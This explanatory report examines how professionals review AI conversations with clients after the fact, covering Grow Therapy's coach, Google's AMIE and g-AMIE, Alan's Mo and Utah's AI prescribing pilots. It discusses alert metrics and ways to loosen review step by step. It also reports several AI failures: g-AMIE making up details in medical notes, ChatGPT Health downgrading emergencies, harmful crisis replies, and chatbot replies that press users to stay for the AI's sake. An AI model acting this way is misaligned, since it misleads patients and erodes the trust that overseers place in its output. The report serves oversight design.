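# Asynchronous professional review of AI conversations with clients

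## What asynchronous review is and how a review system is put together

In asynchronous review, therapists, doctors or other professionals let their clients talk with an AI between appointments and read the conversations afterwards rather than live. Grow Therapy, a US company with a network of licensed therapists, works this way, for example. Its app has an AI chat tool named coach, which clients use to go over a recent session, practise skills from therapy or collect topics for the next appointment. Only adults with a current or recent therapy appointment can use it.

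According to Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, a therapist can by default read a summary of each conversation a client has with the AI coach and every message in it. Clients can turn on a private mode that hides their messages unless the system detects a safety concern. When it detects one, the client sees crisis resources, the coach switches off, and an alert appears in the therapist's portal. The therapist then reads the conversation and decides whether the client regains access to the coach. Nobody at the company follows the chats live, but its clinical team later reads a random sample of them, along with conversations the software has flagged.

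*Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Grow, reports that nearly 80,000 clients used the system in its first five months, by the company's own count. How much the clinical team reads is less clear. The white paper says the team reviews "a portion of all interactions", while the help page says a small team reviews messages "on rare occasions". Both can be true if the portion is small, but neither document gives a number.

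### Between live supervision and none

The word "asynchronous" is older than these tools. *Telehealth Terms*, a glossary from the US Medicaid programme, applies it to any contact that needs no real-time interaction, including images, recordings, survey responses and messages that a clinician answers later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chat system. In this design, the AI takes the patient's history and a physician reviews the case later. The AI withholds all individual medical advice until the physician approves it. Coach has no such approval step, so the client has read every reply before the therapist sees any of it.

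*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used live supervision instead. In the study, 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care visit while a board-certified physician watched throughout over a shared screen. The physicians were told to interrupt if they saw an immediate concern for harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards they stayed on the call to correct any errors. They never had to interrupt, but with 100 conversations that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the study excluded emergencies and mental health complaints. Live supervision also took up a physician's time for every conversation in full, which asynchronous review tries to avoid.

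General-purpose chatbots are at the other end, and many people use them for emotional support without any professional knowing. People disagree about whether a professional needs to be involved at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* collects several experts' answers. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, argues there that no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed conditions alone. A clinician who reviews conversations can step in during a crisis and correct the AI's errors, and the main drawback Jacobson sees is the cost. Therabot got its good results in a trial where researchers checked its conversations against best therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The law professor Hank Greely would also require a human for now, but would drop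 the requirement if developers could show that the AI alone does at least as well. Greely also allows that human involvement may sometimes make care worse. A comparison of harm rates with and without review would settle the matter, but that evidence does not yet exist.

Oversight also involves more than reading transcripts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people must both monitor the AI and intervene when necessary, with enough understanding and control to do so. Without these, an organisation makes its staff responsible for harm they cannot prevent. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, similarly argues that reviewers who cannot do the checking provide false assurance. Asynchronous review is exposed to this problem because the reviewer always comes in after the AI has replied and, in a system like coach, can change only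 what happens next.

### The stages, from conversation to correction

A review system has seven stages: conversation, flag, alert, reviewer's screen, decision, contact with the client, and feedback to the system. Coach has some version of each.

Much of the later review workload depends on which clients talk with the AI. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* lists clients for whom coach may be unsuitable, including people who have active psychosis, are in a severe mental health crisis or have poor reality testing. If therapists follow that advice, fewer conversations will need attention. Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* also tells clients that coach is not a crisis tool, which may keep some emergencies out of the chat, though surely not all.

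A flag is an automatic mark that a conversation may need attention. *Building coach*, Smalley's account on the company's engineering blog, describes two large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) running in parallel. One writes the replies, and the other checks every client message for signs of self-harm, harm to others or physical distress. The engineers decided against putting another classifier in front of both because each extra model call delays the reply. For moderate distress, such as a client coping with a gambling addiction, coach offers targeted resources and asks structured follow-up questions without pausing the chat. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or flags conversations, also scores the replies as the chat goes on and checks for safety concerns that the other layers missed.

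A flag becomes an alert once it reaches a person whose job is to act on it. In coach, the safety model's flags go to the client's therapist, and the LLM judge's flags go to the company's clinical team. Grow's help page sets no response window for the therapist, meaning a deadline by which someone must look at the alert or contact the client. An alert from late on Friday could therefore wait until the therapist next opens the portal. The crisis resources and the pause have to be automatic so that they reach the client immediately, even when no one is at work.

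The therapist can read coach conversations in the client's chart, which lists them by date with a summary and the full messages. The same material appears in the preparation view for upcoming appointments and in the video call. Therapists using this system therefore routinely read conversations around appointments, but an alert can prompt them to read sooner.

The therapist then decides in the software whether to switch coach back on. The harder clinical question is whether this client needs a call today, which Grow Therapy (2026), in its launch announcement, leaves to the therapist's discretion. Contact with the client is a separate stage because a therapist can read an alert, reach a sound judgement and still not make the call. A log of opened alerts would not show whether the call was made.

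Last, reviewers' findings help improve the system. When the safety model flags a conversation by mistake, Grow's clinical team can restore the client's access and use the case to adjust the model's prompt (its written instructions). The team can also test a new version of a prompt on live traffic in a "shadow mode" that clients never see. False flags are easy to learn from because a person sees each one, but a missed case produces no alert, so the team will find it only if the LLM judge or the random sample catches it.

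### Four numbers and a table

Four quantities describe how well flagging works. The base rate is the share of all conversations that need attention. Sensitivity is the share of those conversations that the system flags. Specificity is the share of conversations not needing attention that the system leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that actually need attention, and reviewers notice its effect in their daily work.

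*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives real counts for all four. The study examined Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts, and looked for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had assessed each conversation four times, and a conversation counted as flagged if at least three runs reported a risk.

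| | Risk present | No risk present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The base rate was 6 in 600, or 1.0%. The judge flagged all six real cases, a sensitivity of 100%, and did not flag 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Only 6 of its 11 flags were right, a positive predictive value of 55%. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 594 of the 600 conversations, or 99%, but would have missed every client at risk.

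With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for that perfect sensitivity extends down to 54%, so a judge that misses nearly half of real cases could still have produced this table. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Positive predictive value falls as cases get rarer, even when the flagging is no less accurate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate is based on users and the Ash figure on conversations, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a mental health app would probably have a higher rate of such conversations than a general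 chatbot, so a service should measure its own base rate before using another service's alert settings.

Grow's main safety claim, made in its launch announcement, is that its system correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns in the conversations the company's clinicians checked. This appears to be a sensitivity figure, and its reliability depends on how well the clinicians searched for missed cases. If they looked mostly at conversations the system had already flagged, the 99% would be little evidence of how it performed on the rest. Outside researchers may not fill this gap soon. A Stanford study that Grow Therapy announced in June 2026 will test how leading AI models respond to mental health crises, but it will use de-identified cases that coach's screening had sent for human review, which cannot show what the screening missed.

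### What three older fields contribute

The nearest precedent for asynchronous review is remote patient monitoring, which collects readings or symptom reports from patients at home and alerts staff when one crosses a limit. Too much data has been one of its problems. Meda and Brennan-Davies (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model*, cite a study of implanted defibrillators in which only 6.6% of the data received required clinical action, and they found that staff were often unsure who should respond. The field offers tested ways to sort alerts and assign them to people, but a conversation is much harder to check against a limit than a blood pressure reading.

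Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many that need no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications, mostly on nurses and hospital monitors, and describes a "crying wolf" effect in which frequent false alarms wear down trust until staff disregard a genuine one. For a review system, this means that extra false flags take up reviewers' time and can also make them slower to act on the true ones.

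Scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research, covers methods that let people with limited time or skill supervise AI whose output they cannot fully check alone. *LLM Wardens* (2026) names two proposals: having two AIs argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and training models to criticise other models' output. Much of this work concerns AI that is more capable than its overseer. A therapist reading a client's chat usually has the skill to judge it but not the time, and the field offers less help with that problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output.

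### An example clinic

Most of the evidence on reviewing AI conversations comes from health care, with scattered cases from teaching, finance, law and social care. The simplest possible system is to read every conversation, as lawyers at People's Law School, a Canadian non-profit, have done with its public legal information chatbot, Beagle+. The school's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* reports that the lawyers judged 99% of the conversations legally accurate. This system needs no flags to find bad answers, but it works only while the lawyers have time to read everything. The school's *Beagle+ is generating attention* describes a pilot of an AI tool that assesses conversations alongside them.

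Suppose a clinic's clients hold 2,000 AI conversations a week, of which about 20 need a person's attention. That 1% rate matches the Ash sample, which had six cases in 600, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.2%, or 8 to 44 of this clinic's conversations a week. The clinicians in that study looked only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so a clinic that also counts violence at home, trouble with medication or a harmful answer from the AI would probably find more.

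Suppose a conversation lasts ten minutes and takes three minutes to read afterwards. Watching all 2,000 live would take about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine full-time staff. Reading them all later would take 100 hours, nearly all of it spent on the 1,980 conversations that need no action. The clinic doesn't have the staff time for either, so it uses software to choose most of what its reviewers read.

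## Review before or after the AI's advice reaches the client

The clinic also has to decide when its reviewers read the AI's advice. They can approve advice before the client sees it, check each reply within minutes, read the whole conversation later, or read only a sample of conversations. Later review costs less and doesn't keep clients waiting, but more can go wrong before a reviewer sees the advice.

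The timing of review matters more when harm can follow quickly. If the AI tells a client on Monday night to stop taking a medicine, a therapist who reads the chat on Thursday is too late. A poor suggestion about sleep habits can usually wait for the next appointment. Approval before release can stop bad advice from the AI, but it does little for a client who is already in danger when the chat begins, and it may make that client wait longer for an answer.

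### What each timing costs the clinic

The table uses the earlier assumptions about the clinic and three more: 200 of the 2,000 weekly conversations lead to advice specific enough to need approval, each approval takes five minutes, and clients can use the AI 16 hours a day.

| When the reviewer checks | Harm the check can still prevent | Reviewer hours a week | What the client waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
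| Before every AI message | Almost any harm from a bad reply | About 333 | Every reply |
| Before specific advice only | Harm from that advice | About 17 | The advice, perhaps until the next working day |
| Within 15 minutes of each message | Harm that takes longer than the check | About 224 | Nothing |
| Afterwards, every conversation | Harm that takes days to develop | 100 | Nothing |
| Afterwards, a 5% sample | Mostly harm to later clients | 5 | Nothing |

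Reading all 2,000 conversations takes only 100 hours, but the clinic needs 224 reviewer hours because reviewers must be on call. Spread evenly over the 112 opening hours, the conversations would arrive at about 18 an hour, which is 54 minutes of reading. A single reviewer would fall behind on any busy evening, so the clinic needs two on duty throughout opening hours.

About 20 conversations a week need attention, and the 5% sample would include one of them on average. The sample is mainly useful for finding faults in the system that the clinic can fix for other clients. A clinic can also combine these options, for example by holding medication advice for approval and letting all other replies through.

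### How g-AMIE holds back advice

Vedadi and colleagues built the most detailed example of approval before release. Their system, g-AMIE (the g is for "guardrailed"), interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It may not offer a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or recommend treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to that patient's needs.

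The interview has three phases. The AI first asks about the patient's main complaint, other symptoms and medical history. It then makes a provisional list of diagnoses, which it doesn't share with the patient, and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it reads back a summary, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

A second AI agent, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn to limit delays. The researchers added this agent because they didn't trust instructions alone to enforce the ban on such advice. A model trained to be helpful may give a diagnosis if a worried patient pushes for one. When one actor in the study asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined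 to discuss specific possibilities. A real patient would stay worried until the physician reviewed the case.

After the interview, a third agent writes a medical note in four parts: what the patient reported, what anyone has measured or observed, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side in a "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed through one-hour interviews with 10 outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

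The ban depends on people agreeing about what counts as advice, but when three raters labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AI dialogues, their agreement was only 80%. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A therapy clinic would have the same difficulty classifying a breathing exercise or a suggestion to talk to a partner. It would need written examples of what the AI may say without approval, and some advice would probably still reach clients unreviewed.

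### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases played by trained actors. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians were also barred from giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Experienced physicians then reviewed every case in the cockpit without knowing which of the three had done the interview. A separate panel of physicians graded the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the final decisions.

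The panel judged that g-AMIE kept to the ban in 90.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, while the human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. An automated grader found g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians. The researchers warn against reading these results as a general ranking, because the human clinicians had no training in an unfamiliar, text-only way of working, and physicians in particular learn to connect questions with diagnoses as they go.

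The reviewing physicians accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 draft messages (93.3%), including those they edited first. In 55% of cases, they saw no clinically significant reason to change the message. They also accepted 93.3% of the messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% of those from the early-career physicians.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is plausible because the physician no longer does the interview, but the two times come from different studies. g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, the reviewers said that checking and editing were hard work. A clinic should time its own reviewers before planning its staffing around a 40% saving.

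### Did the physicians' edits help?

On average, the edits did not significantly improve g-AMIE's work. They improved the quality of its diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. In the plan of care, the physicians tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests. The panel judged that the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

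Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the panel judged the notes by different standards. A reviewer might shorten a note for the next doctor, reword it for the patient or add what an insurer would want to see. A panel member who had a different use in mind could mark the note down for the same change. Many edits to g-AMIE's notes cut text, including its reasons for the diagnoses it listed. The usual standards for a good note, such as brevity, may also suit AI-written notes less well.

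This is probably part of the explanation, but I doubt it is all of it.

The same panel found that the same reviewers' edits tended to improve the human clinicians' diagnoses, so the panel could recognise a better note. The quality of the first draft probably matters as well. An editor can improve a good draft only a little but can easily make it worse, and the researchers mention regression towards the mean. They also gave the reviewers only general instructions and no training in the task.

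The result weakens the case for using sign-off to polish every message. It is weaker evidence on whether sign-off protects against rare, serious errors, because 60 cases are too few to contain many. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. In one case, its note left out the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then listed the absence of that pain as evidence against gallbladder inflammation. The reviewers also declined to send 4 of the 60 messages. To measure this protection, researchers would need to put known dangerous errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers stop.

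A sensible response is for the clinic to ask reviewers for fewer edits. They could correct factual errors, add missing safety advice or hold the message back, but leave the style alone. That would save time and might avoid some of the damage, though nobody has tested it yet.

### AMIE with real patients

The g-AMIE study used actors, but when the AMIE researchers began studying real patients, they supervised the chats live. In the Boston study, which ran from April to November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues also dropped the ban on advice. At the end of each chat, AMIE gave the patient a tentatively worded list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The researchers withheld only its full management plan from patients and doctors. They paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read all the data.

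The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when they had something to add. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

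Two of the three additions were about emergencies. If the review had come later, those patients would have waited hours or days for the same information. A count of "zero safety stops" therefore leaves out some of what the live supervisors contributed.

The study also tested later review, because the patient's own doctor was supposed to read the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records. Some doctors found it inefficient to get the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Of the 44 who had read it, three quarters found it helpful.

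Live supervision had its own drawbacks. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the screen sharing, and roughly 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

Google will next compare the AI with standard practice in a nationwide randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the study in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, but did not say whether physicians will watch the chats live, approve the advice or read the transcripts later.

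### Checking message by message

g-AMIE can make the patient wait because the advice comes once, at the end. A tutor's help comes a line at a time, so a pupil who waits until tomorrow for each reply has no tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British secondary schools that kept approval before release and had people do it on the spot. The trial took place on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, and used LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors supervised its chats in a study of 165 pupils, and a message went to the pupil only after a tutor had approved it.

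The tutors approved more than 76% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with a change of one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. They did more than this to the remaining messages, up to 24%, but some of those may have been correct, since a tutor may rewrite a correct hint to suit a particular pupil. Reviewing the approved messages was still necessary, because a tutor has to read a message to know that it needs no change. The arrangement gives strong protection, but it saves little staff time unless one tutor can follow several pupils at once.

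Alan, a French health insurer, chose to have general practitioners (GPs) review its AI's advice just after the patient sees it. The AI agent, Mo, answers medical questions in a chat service where GPs were already on duty. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) explains that the patient sees each of Mo's messages at once and a GP must rate it within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any point. A GP who hides a message must also take over the conversation. After every chat with Mo, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient personally to confirm or add to the advice.

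Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the GPs rated 1,265 messages from Mo. They marked 45 as poor and hid 3, and the researchers report no harm from the hidden ones. Of 298 completed conversations, the GPs rated 95% good or excellent overall and none dangerous, though they found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. The GPs who rated Mo were also supervising it, and there was no independent panel. Mo also handled easier cases than the service as a whole, because it passed 41% of conversations straight to people, including those with signs of mental health distress.

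Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and there were only about four Mo messages per conversation, so a whole chat can end within about six minutes, well before the fifteen-minute deadline for rating its first message. GPs may often have been faster than the rule required, but Lizée and colleagues don't report actual review times. Much of the protection therefore comes from the personal message at the end, which reaches the patient even when the GP has read nothing until then.

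The GP rates each message, reads the full conversation and writes to the patient, and the study did not measure how long that takes compared with simply answering the question. Patients waited 0.2 minutes for a typical reply instead of 4.8, and gave slightly higher scores for clarity and overall satisfaction, though they rated only about a fifth of eligible conversations.

The 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot is closer to the clinic's situation. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitored all its responses and contacted participants after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern. Vedadi and colleagues add that conversations could reach a human clinician within minutes. A clinic that used a similar chatbot with weekly review could not count on the trial's good results, because trial participants who received bad advice could expect a prompt correction.

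### Loosening review in steps

A service can begin by having a professional approve everything before it reaches the client, then move to lighter review as its record grows. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

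The short list matters as much as the steps. If a skin treatment causes irritation, a physician usually has time to spot the mistake and tell the patient to stop, so later review can still prevent much of the harm. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could be dangerous.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The patient shows photo ID and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, other medicines and changes in health. A patient whose prescription the AI won't renew can get a free video consultation with a doctor (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot covers only people on stable treatment for chronic conditions, and it excludes medicines that are higher-risk or need regular laboratory tests (Medical Economics, 2026).

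Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed its AI matching doctors' decisions in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the sample was small. Even so, physicians disagreed with about one in eleven recommended renewals, and because approval came before release, someone could act on those disagreements in time. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

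Accounts differ on how physicians review Doctronic's prescription renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that they review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a US law firm, says that they verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class matters because, with a single total, the AI could reach 250 mostly on blood pressure tablets and then renew antidepressants with hardly any record on them.

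Doctors disagree about whether Utah is moving too fast. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes the Utah Academy of Family Physicians, which sees a willingness to go ahead without the necessary guardrails, and Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls the programme "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice." Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, does not see it as a major concern. Doctronic argues that delay also does harm, since people who can't get a renewal in time may skip doses. Better data on how often the AI renews something it shouldn't, and on how often patients now go without their medicine, would narrow this disagreement.

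### What should justify each step

The thresholds in these reports are numbers of patients or prescriptions, which measure how much checking has been done. The decision to loosen review should depend on what the checkers found. Alan came closer to this. It opened Mo to its own employees, then to a small share of members under specially trained GPs, and then to half of all members, and each stage lasted until Mo reached set milestones for safety and stability. Lizée and colleagues do not publish the milestones, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

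Before a service moves from approving advice in advance to reviewing it later, it needs to know what approval has been preventing. Reviewers should record each change they make and how much harm the original could have done. As with the Boston chats, finding no harmful errors in 100 cases means the true rate could still be about 3%. That might be acceptable for mild, reversible skin irritation but would be far too high for suicide risk. The service should also check whether a reviewer could still have undone the errors a day later. If most of them would have caused harm within hours, even a low error rate is a weak argument for delaying review.

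A reviewer's agreement with the AI is weaker evidence that the AI is right if the reviewer saw its recommendation first, because they may simply have gone along with it (automation bias). For part of the trial period, reviewers could therefore make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Physicians also disagree with each other, so their disagreement with the AI needs to be compared with that. Doctronic's 91% would be reassuring if a second doctor endorsed 90% of a first doctor's renewals, and worrying if that figure were 99%.

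Moving on to reviewing only a sample is a separate decision, because most clients would then have no reviewer. If 500 reviewed cases contain no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate falls to about 0.6%, which would still allow up to 12 serious errors in the clinic's 2,000 conversations. The service should also look at how often later review led someone to contact a client, and whether the contact came in time to help. If reviewers were still making useful calls every week, switching to a sample would end most of them.

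Permission to loosen review should also lapse when the system changes. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE to a faster model because replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but each model produced half of the 100 conversations. In a stepped scheme, the service should return to an earlier step after such a switch until the new model has its own record.

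The clinic would also need a minimum period for each step. With 200 pieces of advice a week to approve, it would pass Utah's first threshold in half a week and the second in two and a half weeks. Many clients would still be waiting for their next appointment, so their therapists would have had little chance to learn whether the advice had done harm.

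## Deciding which conversations raise an alert

Before software can select conversations for review, the clinic has to decide what the software should look for. Most systems look for suicidal thoughts first. A therapist would also want to know about less obvious problems, whose signs appear in different places.

| What the flag is for | Where the software can look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the client or others | The client's messages | A client describes a plan to end their life |
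| Slow worsening | Several weeks of conversations | A client mentions one bad night in May and sleeps badly every night by late June |
| Medication problems | The client's messages and the prescription record | A client has stopped taking lithium because of a tremor |
| Over-reliance on the AI | Hours of use and both sides of the chat | A client talks with the AI until 3 a.m. and has stopped calling friends |
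| Silence after regular use | The log of when the client used the AI | A client who chatted most evenings hasn't opened the app for two weeks |
| Errors by the AI | The AI's replies | The AI tells a client with chest pain to wait until Monday |

The dangers to look for go beyond suicide. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) divides crises into eight types, including psychosis, eating-disorder behaviour, abuse and neglect. Threats to other people are especially hard to judge, for clinicians as well as software. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) compared psychologists' labels of simulated conversations with the flags of a detector from Sword Health. The detector's harm-to-others flags were right 84% of the time when one psychologist's concern was enough to count, but only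 55% of the time when a majority had to agree. For self-harm, the stricter rule made almost no difference. The clinic should write down what it counts as a threat before it attributes false alarms to the software.

A detector built for crises would miss medication problems that sound like good news. For example, a client who writes that the shaking has gone may have stopped taking the tablets that caused it. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort messages from patients on HIV treatment by what stops them from taking it and by level of risk. The clinic's version would need access to the prescription record, since a missed vitamin and a missed dose of lithium call for different responses.

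When a client stops writing, the software has no text to analyse. It has to compare the gap with the client's usual pattern and ignore gaps with a known cause, such as a holiday or a safety pause that has locked the client out of the chat. Many clients who stop writing will have lost interest or got better. The clinic could start by checking in its records how often a gap came before a missed appointment or a crisis.

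Similarly, heavy use is weak evidence of over-reliance, because a therapist may have assigned daily exercises. A flag for heavy use is more useful when the content of the conversations also suggests over-reliance, for example when the client writes that talking to people no longer seems worth the effort. The AI's replies are also relevant if they encourage the client to stay in the conversation.

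### Why the AI's errors need their own detector

Software that reads only the client's messages can't find a mistake in the AI's reply. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on cases written by clinicians in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. In an asthma case, it identified a blood test result as an early sign of respiratory failure and then explained it away. The patient's message contained nothing that a suicide detector would flag. A detector has to compare the advice with the facts of the case to catch this error.

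The 52% error rate comes from only two emergency scenarios, each in two versions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool made no such error in 128 responses.

Recognising a crisis and replying well to one are also separate skills. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models on sorting messages into types of crisis, and OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini agreed best with human experts. But when the study tested the replies of five models, gpt-4o-mini was among those with markedly higher rates of harmful answers. A clinic therefore can't assume that an AI that detects suicidal thoughts will respond to them safely.

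Checking replies is also hard. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians and four LLM judges to grade chatbots in 90 simulated conversations. The judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but gave the most serious rating to only 77% to 85% of the chatbot behaviour that the clinicians had rated that way. The researchers advise against using a model to judge itself, since it may favour its own answers.

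A detector can also check how the AI's replies treat its relationship with the client. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Microsoft for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, and asking the user to stay for the AI's sake. On test replies labelled by humans, their best version had a sensitivity of 76% and a positive predictive value of 86%, averaged over the eight behaviours. It would not assess the asthma advice, so the clinic would also need a clinical check.

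Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a detection as evidence of harm to any individual or using it to judge particular users or conversations. An over-reliance alert based on such a detector would go beyond what they tested. The clinic could use the results to correct the AI's behaviour and let the therapist raise the subject at the next appointment, without treating the client as at risk.

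### By message, by conversation or by trend

A message-level detector can act within seconds, which matters when the client needs crisis resources immediately. But because it checks every message, it wrongly flags a larger share of harmless conversations than of harmless messages. If a client sends ten messages per conversation and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independent errors would lead it to flag almost 10% of harmless conversations, or about 190 a week at the clinic. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The Sword Health detector wrongly flagged 4% of harmless messages and 15% of harmless conversations.

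Its sensitivity also depended on whether it was measured by message or by conversation. Areias and colleagues found that the detector flagged 57% of the messages that the psychologists had marked as risky, but 92% of the risky conversations. Much of the difference came from timing. In about a third of the risky conversations, the detector first flagged risk at least one message later than the psychologists did. A one-message delay matters less when a reviewer will read the conversation that afternoon than when the AI is about to reply.

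Some risks become clear only over the whole conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) gave models growing portions of Chinese group chats to test how early they could recognise different levels of suicide risk. The models could dismiss irrelevant chats after 30% of the text, but they recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation. Group chats differ from private conversations with an AI, so the exact timing may not apply. Still, a clinic that checks only the opening messages would probably miss some of its most serious cases.

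Scoring the AI's replies one by one can be adequate. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the average score of single exchanges closely tracked the score for the full conversation. But each exchange was scored without the earlier ones, and a reply such as "that sounds like a good plan" can be supportive or dangerous depending on the plan.

A trend flag compares a client's recent conversations with their earlier ones. The software might use an LLM judge to rate distress in every conversation and flag a client whose average has risen for three weeks. This could detect a decline even when no single conversation looks alarming. It could also flag clients who are making progress, because clients who come to trust the process often disclose more painful things. Clients who use the AI once a month would have too few conversations to compare.

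There is much less evidence for trend flags. Akpinar and colleagues found that behaviours in AI replies come in runs. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next one was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. Repeated detections therefore provide information that a single one does not, but the study did not test whether they predict harm to users. Areias and colleagues followed risk within conversations but did not model it across conversations.

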